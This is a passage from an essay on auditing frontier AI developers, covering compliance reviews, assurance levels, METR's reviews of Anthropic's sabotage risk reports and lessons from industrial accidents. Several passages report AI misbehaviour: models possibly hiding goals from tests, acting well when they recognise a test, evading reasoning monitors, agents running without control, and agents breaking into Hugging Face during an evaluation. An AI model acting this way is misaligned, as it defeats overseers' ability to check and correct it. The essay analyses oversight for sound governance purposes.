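These scores matter for compliance reviews because a review only checks whether a developer did what its framework promised. If the framework never promised a risk officer or an internal audit of the safety process, a reviewer would record no breach at a company that had neither. Cohere could comply perfectly with its framework and still have done little that other high-risk industries would recognise as risk management.

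Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks on whether they contained particular commitments, without assessing the quality of those commitments or checking whether anyone kept them, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They conclude that current frameworks work better as tools for companies to improve their risk management than for outsiders to hold companies to account. Supporters of compliance reviews can partly accept this conclusion. A reviewer with access to internal procedures may find more precise rules there than in the published text, although outsiders would then have to trust that the company chose sensible ones.

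### Lapses and reviews so far

Anthropic has reported breaches of its own policy. In a public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 it looked back over the first year and found four places where it had fallen short:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tasks in its test of how well models work autonomously, although one reading of the policy required it to amend the text first.
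- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The evaluations in one domain were not designed to show the sixfold margin of further scaling that the policy wanted between a model and the danger threshold.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is almost certainly true of the three-day delay, which an accountant could have found by checking dates. The missing testing techniques are more worrying, because a model that seems harmless in a weak test may not be harmless when a determined person uses it. A simple count of breaches would give both lapses the same weight. Finding the missing techniques takes someone who knows how such tests should work, which supports pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator.

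Anthropic responded by extending the three-month interval to six months, arguing that the short deadline led to rushed and poorer tests. It also replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates, because its methods could not support a precise figure, and began to track gaps in its testing techniques systematically. The company had respectable reasons for all of these changes, but two of the four rules it had trouble meeting became easier to meet.

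This was a company's account of itself, and a third-party review lets someone outside the company check such an account. Under its current policy, Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, which covers only the policy's main procedural commitments and not "substantive outcomes". In February 2025, G42 announced annual external reviews, along with internal governance audits and a transparency report.

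Neither Anthropic nor G42 appears to have published the result of a compliance review. Anthropic's log, last updated in May 2026, has none. When Anthropic (2026) updated its list of voluntary commitments in July, it cited its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the outside review of its Risk Reports, but no compliance review. In a summary of the framework on its website, G42 promises annual transparency reports but gives no review result.

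Reviews may have taken place in private. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, mentions that Anthropic informally shared information about the use of its reporting system during a review of its scaling policy with METR. The scaling policy requires Anthropic to commission a compliance review but not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a review went well, went badly or never happened, and they lose most of the reassurance that Homewood and colleagues hoped for.

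The outside reviews published so far have assessed whether Anthropic's arguments about risk were convincing, but a convincing argument does not show that Anthropic followed its procedures. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk of two Claude models undermining human control through sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on models automating AI research in May.

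These reviews do show that some of the practical obstacles can be managed. METR read unredacted drafts and still published its opinion. For the Opus 4.6 report, it reviewed the 11 February version and then a 3 March revision, and explained how its two reviews differed. It also committed to publishing another review if the public text changed in ways that affected its views. A compliance reviewer could follow successive versions of a safety framework in the same way.

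### Passing by promising less

The main objection to compliance reviews is that a company can rewrite the rules it is checked against, and Anthropic's 2026 policy revision makes this hard to dismiss. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

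Anthropic still commits to delay in special cases. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Another is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Anthropic limits the commitment because, it argues, if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but it removes a test that a reviewer could have applied in January 2026, when the pause rule was still in force. By March, the reviewer would first have had to show that one of the special cases applied, which depends on facts about other companies.

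Other developers have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to June. Reviewers on the panel called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost". These changes would make a compliance review easier for all four companies to pass.

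Supporters reply that a reviewer can audit changes to a framework too. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets out steps for making a change, and a reviewer can check every one. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose the change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

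Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. An annual reviewer would have to compare each decision with the text in force when it was made, and also consider the changes together, because a series of small ones can add up. For example, Anthropic used to promise to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July it has promised to share them with "at least 200" employees, explaining that some information is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The new promise is narrower, but a reviewer who cared only about testable wording would count it as an improvement because it is easier to check.

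Anthropic's public record of changes is least detailed for the largest revision, version 3.0. The changelog describes it in two sentences as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate explanation. Anthropic (2026) did publish its reasoning on the day of the change. But its website has marked-up comparisons only for versions 3.1 to 3.3, so anyone who wants to know exactly which promises version 3.0 removed has to compare it with the previous version themselves. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem more widely, and argue that without a log and a justification, outsiders cannot easily distinguish sensible adaptation from retreat.

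A reviewer could make the missing comparison by listing every commitment in the old text and marking it as kept, moved, weakened or dropped. It would be most useful to record whether the company was already breaking the old rule, or about to break it, when it made the change. Larkfield might have good reasons to raise its biology threshold in March, but they would deserve more scrutiny if a model had crossed the old threshold in February. To find out, the reviewer would need internal test results and board papers as well as the public changelog.

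The reviewer would also need to know which document to use. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers legal requirements, and kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. A reviewer who read only the legal document could miss a company's most demanding promises, and one who read only the voluntary document could miss promises that carry penalties. The reviewer would also have to read both to notice if a company moved a promise from one to the other.

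Even a complete log would not stop a company from lowering its standards. A reviewer could report that Larkfield dropped its rule on biology tests a week after failing one, that the board approved the change and that the company published it on time. The reviewer would still have to find Larkfield compliant with the new text, because judging whether it is too weak requires an adequacy review.

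## The case for deep audits that judge whether safeguards are adequate

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge whether safeguards are adequate. Under their January 2026 proposal, auditors would verify a company's claims about its safety and security, and also judge its systems and practices against standards such as regulations and industry best practice.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

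An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Larkfield's auditor might find the public chatbot well protected while Larkfield's engineers use a stronger version without the biology filter. Or the auditor might test the chatbot in March, before Larkfield relaxes the filter or lets the model run its own code in April. A model that refuses dangerous requests in an ordinary chat may also cause harm as part of a larger program that chains many small tasks together. And if Larkfield guards its API well but stores the model weights carelessly, a thief could run the model without safeguards.

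The engineers' version is the hardest for outsiders to learn about, and the worry is no longer hypothetical. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that METR investigated the incident. The break-in happened during a test, so an audit limited to products on sale would not have covered it.

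METR had already tried a wider kind of review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed whether AI agents used inside the companies could start running without permission or control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. The pilot covers one of the largest gaps in product testing, but it studied only one type of risk at four companies and did not audit how any of them makes decisions.

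Under the January proposal, the auditor would examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so if Larkfield can't account for a month of it, there may be a model that nobody has mentioned. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence. For example, if the people who wrote the biology report knew that the launch date was already fixed, the auditor should recheck their reassuring result.

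The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes a narrower exercise called confirmatory assessment, in which an outsider checks a developer's own safety findings. The main difference is who decides what to examine. If Larkfield says its filter blocks dangerous biology questions, a confirmatory assessor tests that claim. An auditor of the kind Brundage and colleagues want could also ask who can switch the filter off, whether the internal model has a filter, and whether the biology threshold was sensible. Confirmatory assessment is cheaper and exposes fewer secrets, but it can't reveal much about dangers the company has made no claims about.

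### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels grade the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude at the third level, with high confidence, that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its API, with safeguards on and off; an organisation chart, written statements and some interviews | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
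| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the internals of key systems; safety cases, decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | That their samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including the full internals of every model | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
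| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Almost nothing about the company's honesty | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost figures very uncertain.

At AAL-1, Larkfield's auditors would run their own tests on the new model and read what the company gave them. They would find any dangerous ability that shows up under standard methods, and any glaring contradiction between the safety framework and the other documents. They would probably not discover that staff ignore the framework, because they would be relying mostly on the company's own account. They could fairly conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no sign of a particular danger. But they would learn little about the rest of the company, and their conclusion would soon be out of date.

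At AAL-2, auditors begin to examine governance seriously. They would repeat a sample of Larkfield's tests, read the release checklists and the log of staff concerns, and ask people in different departments how decisions are actually made. They would also check that the model they examined is the one customers use. These checks should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. They could also support a statement that Larkfield followed its release gate for this model, which no AAL-1 audit could. But auditors might still miss a training run that a company hid, or a problem it kept out of every file they sampled.

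The upper assurance levels are meant to address companies that lie. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) called this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and compare the company's use of computing power with its account of what it trained. Someone other than the company must pay them. Most concealment should then fail, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very suspicious outsider would still not rely on such an audit when the stakes are extremely high.

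AAL-4 is for that outsider. It is meant to catch even fairly small hidden training runs by a well-resourced cheat, using tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and rewards for whistleblowers. The paper's example is verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would take the other's word. Some doubt remains even at this level, because no audit can rule out a trick that its designers never thought of.

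Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer, and they count any company with a system no more than about a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leaders, for example companies that had a system within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026. They described AAL-4 as infeasible when they wrote, but thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, only if substantial investment began soon.

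### What outside reviewers have done so far

The closest published examples are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Brundage and colleagues count the October 2025 review, which covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR also read an internal critique of Anthropic's report, interviewed key employees, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming assumptions on which the report's argument depended.

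METR agreed that the risk was low, and its review seems to have improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and seventeen minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, largely because Anthropic had addressed many of the complaints. The main remaining disagreement was over whether the model might pursue bad aims without stating them in its written reasoning, so that a monitor reading it could miss them.

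In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR was less comfortable with the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic set out eight routes by which the model's sabotage could lead to disaster and argued that each added little risk. METR agreed or mostly agreed on all eight, but was uncertain about one of the underlying claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought Anthropic had not analysed deeply enough whether the model might behave well because it recognised a test. Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself was a small survey of its own staff.

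That survey came up again in May, in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which considered whether Opus 4.6 could automate scientific research, including AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on the survey. Sixteen respondents said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

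Five people initially chose a higher answer. After contacting them individually, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR objected to the miscount and expected Anthropic to correct it. The survey's wording was the bigger problem, because someone who thought there was a 40% chance that the model met the threshold would have ticked the most reassuring box. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, asking more people and using more neutral wording, since Anthropic had told staff in the survey's title and introduction that it would help to rule the danger in or out.

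A compliance reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic ran the survey, and a careful one might have caught the miscount. But it takes an adequacy review to object that answers of "below 50%" cannot establish that a risk is very low. METR found the evidence in the report inadequate, though it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests and months of public use supported it.

These reviews are limited in scope. Anthropic chose and wrote the argument, and METR looked for weaknesses in it. The May review did not cover the sections on chemical and biological weapons, and METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate whether automated AI research would give early warning of automation in those fields. Outside review is still irregular. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 Risk Report but had not used it (Mowshowitz,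 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

Brundage told Fortune (2026) that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he founded, is a think tank, and that accounting firms, testing companies or new startups could carry out the audits. AVERI does not do audits itself, so it still depends on other organisations to show that a deep audit of a whole company is possible.

### How safe is safe enough?

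An auditor needs a standard to judge whether safeguards are adequate, and there is no agreed standard yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), even the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

Brundage and colleagues admit that there is no accepted set of criteria detailed enough for auditors to use. They propose starting with existing company policies, laws and good practice elsewhere in the industry, and having experts write criteria for the gaps. They want the goals of an audit to stay stable while the methods change with the technology. They also mention proposals for governments to set a level of risk that companies must stay below and for private bodies to work out how, but they do not commit to any particular scheme.

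This is reasonable up to a point, and METR's reviews suggest that auditors can do a good part of the work without an agreed threshold. For example, people who disagree completely about acceptable risk could still agree that sixteen survey answers are not enough evidence to support the words "very low".

The remaining part, deciding whether a risk is acceptable, is much harder. METR accepted that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Even if everyone believes this, Larkfield's directors can't conclude from it alone whether they should release a model with a risk like that, because most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are not Larkfield's customers or shareholders and never agreed to the risk. An expert in biological weapons can estimate the danger better than most people, but has no special authority to decide how much of it the public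 should bear. Until a government or some other legitimate body sets a limit, an auditor who calls such a risk acceptable is partly giving a personal opinion.

The timetable of the White House accord shows that practice is far from having settled standards. Stan reports that the six companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place. The companies will write these standards themselves and could hire auditors before the standards are in place.

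### Too few people who can do it

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that has no counterpart on the audit team. By that standard, Larkfield's audit team would need at least a biologist, a security specialist, someone who has trained large models, and someone who knows how to read board minutes.

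AI developers keep working with the same few organisations. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, including METR. If METR's methods miss a type of problem, it may go undetected at two of the leading developers.

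A small field also makes independence difficult. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove them.

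Brundage and colleagues would deal with the shortage by dividing the work. A large professional firm could work with specialists, as Homewood and colleagues also suggest, but the firm would remain responsible for the whole audit. A lead auditor could not hold shares in the audited company, but someone who had recently worked there might do a narrow technical task if the audit report disclosed the connection. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation system and training for university researchers, who have many of the right skills and fewer conflicts of interest. They want legal protection for auditors acting in good faith, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for fear of a lawsuit.

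Some ordinary auditing rules would be hard to apply even then. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An audit firm that served only the six companies in the accord and charged them equal fees would get almost 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for frontier AI, or that firms could take on other kinds of work. But a higher limit would weaken the protection, and a firm with plenty of other business may have fewer people who know frontier models well.

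They also warn against pushing demand up faster than auditors can meet it, because this would encourage shortcuts. The accord's deadline for the companies to hire auditors may do this. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a careful firm can still take its time.

### When an opinion goes further than the evidence

It is also easy to read too much into an adequacy opinion. Financial auditors have long faced this problem, since many people think a clean audit means there is no fraud, when the auditor has promised much less. More people would probably see a headline saying that auditors found Larkfield's safeguards adequate than would read the pages explaining which model the auditors tested and what they had to take on trust.

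The assurance levels are largely meant to address this. Brundage and colleagues would require each audit report to state its level, what it covered and left out, and the reasons for each conclusion. The company could publish a summary, which the auditor would confirm was fair. They also want assurance to lapse or drop to a lower level after important changes, such as a new model version or different safeguards, so that a company can't keep advertising an opinion about a system it has replaced.

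METR's May review shows why an expiry date is useful. Work on it officially began on 6 March, and it came out on 8 May. By then Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, and METR pointed out that the review's conclusions did not apply to that model. The review was careful, and two months is not long for such work, but a reader who wanted to know about Anthropic's most capable model would have learned little from it.

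Timing is a more serious problem for release decisions. In its March review, METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR said it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. In both cases, some of the most persuasive evidence came from observing the model after its release. An auditor at Larkfield's release gate would not have that evidence and would need to ask the company for much more before giving the same opinion.

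## The case that process audits reassure without making anyone safer

Sceptics think an audit mostly changes a company's paperwork, whereas certifiers, compliance reviewers and adequacy reviewers all expect it to change how the company handles danger. The sceptics can cite decades of industrial accidents as evidence.

Critics argue that process audits do little to reduce risk. They also make the bolder claim that audits can increase risk, because directors and regulators worry less after a good result.

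### Making an organisation auditable

In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics (LSE), argues that organisations reshape themselves to suit their auditors. The process starts with governments, which, according to LSE's description of his research, moved away from governing directly and came to rely on regulators and on organisations' own controls. Somebody then has to check those controls. An auditor can't watch every nurse or trader at work, so the auditor examines the system that the hospital or bank uses to watch them. The auditor needs targets, scores and records of who approved what, so an organisation that lacks these has to create them.

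Before Larkfield's first audit, its safety advisory group might have argued for an hour about a biology test, until its most experienced member said she didn't trust the result but couldn't yet explain why. An auditor can do little with that remark. After the audit, Larkfield gives the group a form for rating each risk from 1 to 5, and she records her doubt as a 3. The file is much easier to audit, but the executive who reads it no longer learns that the group's most experienced member distrusted the result.

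Power describes two possible outcomes, decoupling and colonisation. In decoupling, the company builds a layer of forms and committees for the auditor while everybody else works as before. In colonisation, staff adopt the auditor's values in the work itself and start to prefer tasks that leave good records. A tester at Larkfield might run ten standard tests with tidy results instead of spending a week on one strange behaviour that may lead nowhere.

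Auditing keeps expanding despite this kind of criticism. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power argues that this happens because keeping an audit trail shapes the people who keep it, as well as producing accounts for the auditor. A company could therefore keep adding records long after anyone remembers what they were for.

This argument is persuasive about how audits can go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they do. Some of the changes that audits cause are also desirable. If Larkfield starts recording dissent in its minutes only because an auditor will ask for it, the directors can still read the dissent.

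### Safety work and the safety of work

Safety researchers have reached similar conclusions by studying industrial companies. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as activities done mainly to manage safety, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. Writing a risk assessment is safety work whether or not it makes anyone safer. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is primarily a performance, though it may also help prevent injuries.

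*Smoke screen safety*, a critical blog post, lists the four kinds of safety work in their model. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated work proves it to outsiders, administrative work sets and follows rules, and physical work changes the workplace. At Larkfield, the chief executive's speech about safety would be social work, and the risk register would be administrative work. Installing the biology filter or removing an agent's access to company servers would be closest to physical work. A governance audit is itself demonstrated work, and much of its evidence comes from administrative work.

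Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrate on social, demonstrated and administrative work. They find it harder to make physical changes, and line managers' aims take priority over their advice. They often couldn't say what a given task was meant to accomplish. An auditor who judged such a team by its output might rate it highly without learning whether the work had made anyone safer.

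A safety document can also serve a purpose that has little to do with safety. In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, a theoretical paper, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) point out that some documents let work begin by clearing an obstacle such as a contractual requirement. A release gate is one such obstacle. If Larkfield can't launch without an impact assessment, someone will write one, and that person may care more about the launch date than about biological risk.

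Auditors may also look in the wrong part of the company. In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, a case study of industrial firms, Bjelle and Sydnes conclude that the firms managed safety largely through experience on the shop floor, with few formal procedures. The audits, however, concentrated on formal documents and on evidence from higher levels of management. The firms may have been very safe, but the auditors were poorly placed to know.

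### What audits get companies to fix

One test of the sceptics' case is what happens after an auditor finds a fault. *Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024), whose subtitle says that audits "provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems", examined 327 corrective actions, the steps a company is supposed to take in response to an audit. Only about 16% were strongly connected to the hazard behind the audit question, according to a LinkedIn post cited in *Do your audits identify critical safety issues?*, a blog post by TapRooT, which sells training in accident investigation.

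Suppose an auditor asks whether Larkfield's filter blocks dangerous biology questions and finds that engineers have switched it off for some large customers. The corrective action is to add a list of exempt customers to the filter policy. Larkfield does this, and the auditor closes the finding. The policy now matches practice, but the filter is still off for those customers.

The 16% figure is damaging, but it doesn't mean that the other 84% of actions only addressed paperwork. Some may have been less directly connected to the hazard and still done some good. The figure also describes what companies were told to do and doesn't measure how many accidents the audits prevented. Hutchinson is less dismissive than the paper's title. On the podcast The Safety of Work, his answer to whether audits improve the safety of work was "Possibly, but it depends", but he complained that some audits were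 very badly suited to finding out how people do their daily work.

### Three accidents

Fire and explosions on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people in July 1988. Five years earlier, auditors reviewing its fire protection had objected to the practice of switching the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, to protect them from the pump intakes. The auditors recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless someone was diving close to an intake, but the platform's managers didn't adopt this. On the night of the fire the pumps were on manual and, as HSM's *Why safety audits fail* recounts, staff couldn't reach the controls to start them. Lord Cullen's public inquiry also found that workers routinely departed from the permit system, which was supposed to stop anyone starting equipment under maintenance. Senior managers heard of no problems with the system and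 concluded that it was working.

In September 1998, a heat exchanger failed at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, releasing gas that caught fire and killed two workers. A flow of hot oil had stopped, the steel had become cold and brittle, and the operators restarted the oil without knowing that this could crack the metal. About six months before the accident, a team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, had assessed the plant's safety management system and reported that staff understood it and used it extensively. The assessment didn't reveal that Esso had never carried out a planned systematic study of the hazards in that part of the plant. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident thought the management system had tended to "take on a life of its own", and that maintaining it had drawn attention away from the plant.

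In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people in or near temporary office trailers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then reviewed all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP's process safety audits mainly checked whether legally required systems were in place, rather than whether they worked. The panel also questioned the auditors' qualifications and BP's reliance on its own staff to do the audits. BP had judged the safety of its processes largely by personal injury rates, which mostly reflect accidents such as falls. By that measure, Texas City had just had the best year in its history. Some of the problems were already on record, because a 2003 audit had reported a large number of overdue safety actions.

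### Which of these failures an AI developer could repeat

Investigators have found similar faults in many other accidents. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, searched 44 major accident reports for statements about what an audit could have done but didn't. They identified nine failures, including misjudging how serious a threat was, doing too little about a known problem that was getting worse, and concentrating on paperwork at the expense of operations. The most worrying audits "failed silently", with auditors missing a threat while praising the company.

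An audit of a frontier developer could easily assess its system only as it exists on paper, as Esso's did. Certification is the most prone to this, followed by compliance reviews that rely only on policies and minutes. But AI developers have one advantage over gas plants, because much of their work is recorded automatically. An auditor at Longford would have had to question the operators to find out what they didn't know about cold steel, whereas an auditor at Larkfield could query the live system to see which customers have the filter switched on.

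Good news also reaches senior managers more easily than bad news, and this is probably as true of AI companies as of oil companies. It can happen without anyone lying. A tester might write that the model "may have underperformed because it recognised the test", her manager might shorten this to "some uncertainty remains", and the directors might then read that the model passed. In a small real example, METR found that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly more reassuring than the replies themselves. Auditors may also grow too close to the companies they audit, and would then soften the bad news further before it reached the public.

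AI developers can make much the same mistake that BP made with injury rates. Larkfield can count how often its chatbot gives rude, false or forbidden answers, and report that the rate fell by half. That improvement is worthwhile, but it is little evidence about whether an agent inside the company could disable its own monitoring, or whether a patient expert could get help with a weapon. Catastrophes produce hardly any data, so managers who want a number for the board will tend to use common harms instead. Dekker (2025) warns in *Now playing* that overconfidence in incident-free figures encourages people to keep risks quiet. If a developer boasts that it has had no serious incidents, its staff have a reason not to report the first one.

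Findings that nobody acts on are common in other industries. HSM describes audit reports that sit unused, with the columns for deadlines and names left empty. It gives the example of the 2016 New Jersey Transit crash, which killed one person and injured 114. Federal auditors had already called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on board, but the railway had not provided them by the time of the crash. AI developers can also close a finding in a way that a refinery cannot, by retiring the model it concerns. If an auditor finds a weakness in Larkfield's April model, Larkfield can mark the finding as closed in July because it has retired that model, even though the July model may well have the same weakness.

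Some developers now write safety cases, which carry the further danger that their writers may simply argue for what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had treated it as a paperwork exercise because they assumed the aircraft was safe after some thirty years of flying. They had left 40% of the hazards open. An AI company that writes its safety case after setting its launch date is under similar pressure to argue that its system is safe.

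Auditing a frontier AI developer would be harder in one respect than auditing an industrial plant. The auditors in the industrial cases missed hazards that somebody already understood. Metallurgists knew that very cold steel can crack, and refinery engineers knew that overfilling a tower is dangerous. Auditors at a frontier developer would often be looking for hazards that nobody understands well, with much less past experience to guide them.

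### Better audits or fewer

Defenders of audits reply that the people who led the inquiries had studied the failures in more detail than almost anyone, and still recommended improving audits rather than abolishing them. Lord Cullen wanted platform operators to audit their own safety management systems regularly, and the regulator to review those audits and carry out more if it saw fit. The Baker panel recommended that BP's board hire an independent monitor for at least five years. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them much shorter and easier to understand.

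This reply has some weight, though less than it first appears. An inquiry has to recommend something, and after a bad audit the obvious recommendation is a better one. Power would expect inquiries to recommend better audits whether or not those audits worked.

A stronger reply is that an audit that prevents an accident leads to no inquiry. If audits prevented nine explosions in ten, investigators would still write only about the tenth, and every report would describe an audit that failed. We can therefore learn a lot from the 44 reports about how audits fail, but almost nothing about how often. Investigators also know which hazard killed people, so the clue that an auditor overlooked seems more obvious than it was. But defenders of audits can't count every site without an accident as a success, since many of those sites would have been fine without an audit. Statistical studies of audited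 sites and their later accident records are a better way to settle this.

*Auditing of AI* (2024) cites the history of food safety as evidence that audits can reduce the risk of incidents but never eliminate it. It adds that an audit is only as strong as the institutions behind it. This matters for AI because most developers can still choose whether to cooperate. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes that auditors grade frameworks from A to F, acknowledges that success would depend on developers cooperating fully and not interfering. Otherwise, a company's grade could partly reflect what it chose to show.

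The sceptics also have to say what should replace audits. Dekker recommends curiosity and open conversation about the obstacles people meet in their work. That sounds sensible, but critics of this school of safety research complain that its methods have little evidence behind them. Auditors can also have these conversations, for example by spending a day with Larkfield's release engineers and asking which checks they skip when they are in a hurry. The Institution of Chemical Engineers makes a similar point in *Issue 13*, which urges companies to seek assurance about their operations "rather than reassurance that everything is ok".

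The modest claim therefore looks right about audits that compare documents with other documents, which are common. It applies much less to audits in which the auditor reruns tests and checks live systems. The bolder claim, that audits make companies less safe, has less support. The Esso and BP cases show that a good audit result can coexist with serious danger, but it is hard to know whether the companies' managers would have been more alert without that result.

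A board that took the sceptics seriously could still commission an audit and judge it by what the company changed in response. Larkfield's directors could ask how many of last year's findings led the company to change a safeguard, restrict a model or delay a release, and how many led only to a new version of a document. If nearly all of them led only to new documents, the directors would have good reason to distrust this year's clean result.

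## What interviews, walkthroughs and documents can establish

An auditor usually arrives after the company has made its decisions, and has to work out from records and memories how it made them. Sceptics doubt that an outsider can do this, because staff know what auditors like to hear and the decisive conversation may not have been recorded. Auditors reply that staff would find it hard to keep a tidied-up account consistent across a dozen people, their messages and a server log. The accuracy of the findings depends largely on the auditor's methods.

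*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes governance audits as relying mainly on interviews, document review and walkthroughs, which makes them cheaper and less disruptive than audits of models or security systems. The standard guidance on such methods is ISO 19011. Its fourth edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026), appeared in May. ISO wrote it mainly for companies that audit themselves or their suppliers, but outside auditors can use it too. The public draft (ISO, 2025) describes the working steps in detail, though the final wording may differ in places.

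### Criteria first, then documents

Suppose an auditor wants to know how Larkfield decides whether to switch off its biology filter for a customer. Company policy allows this for a vaccine laboratory, for example, but only if the head of safeguards first approves the request in writing and sets an end date.

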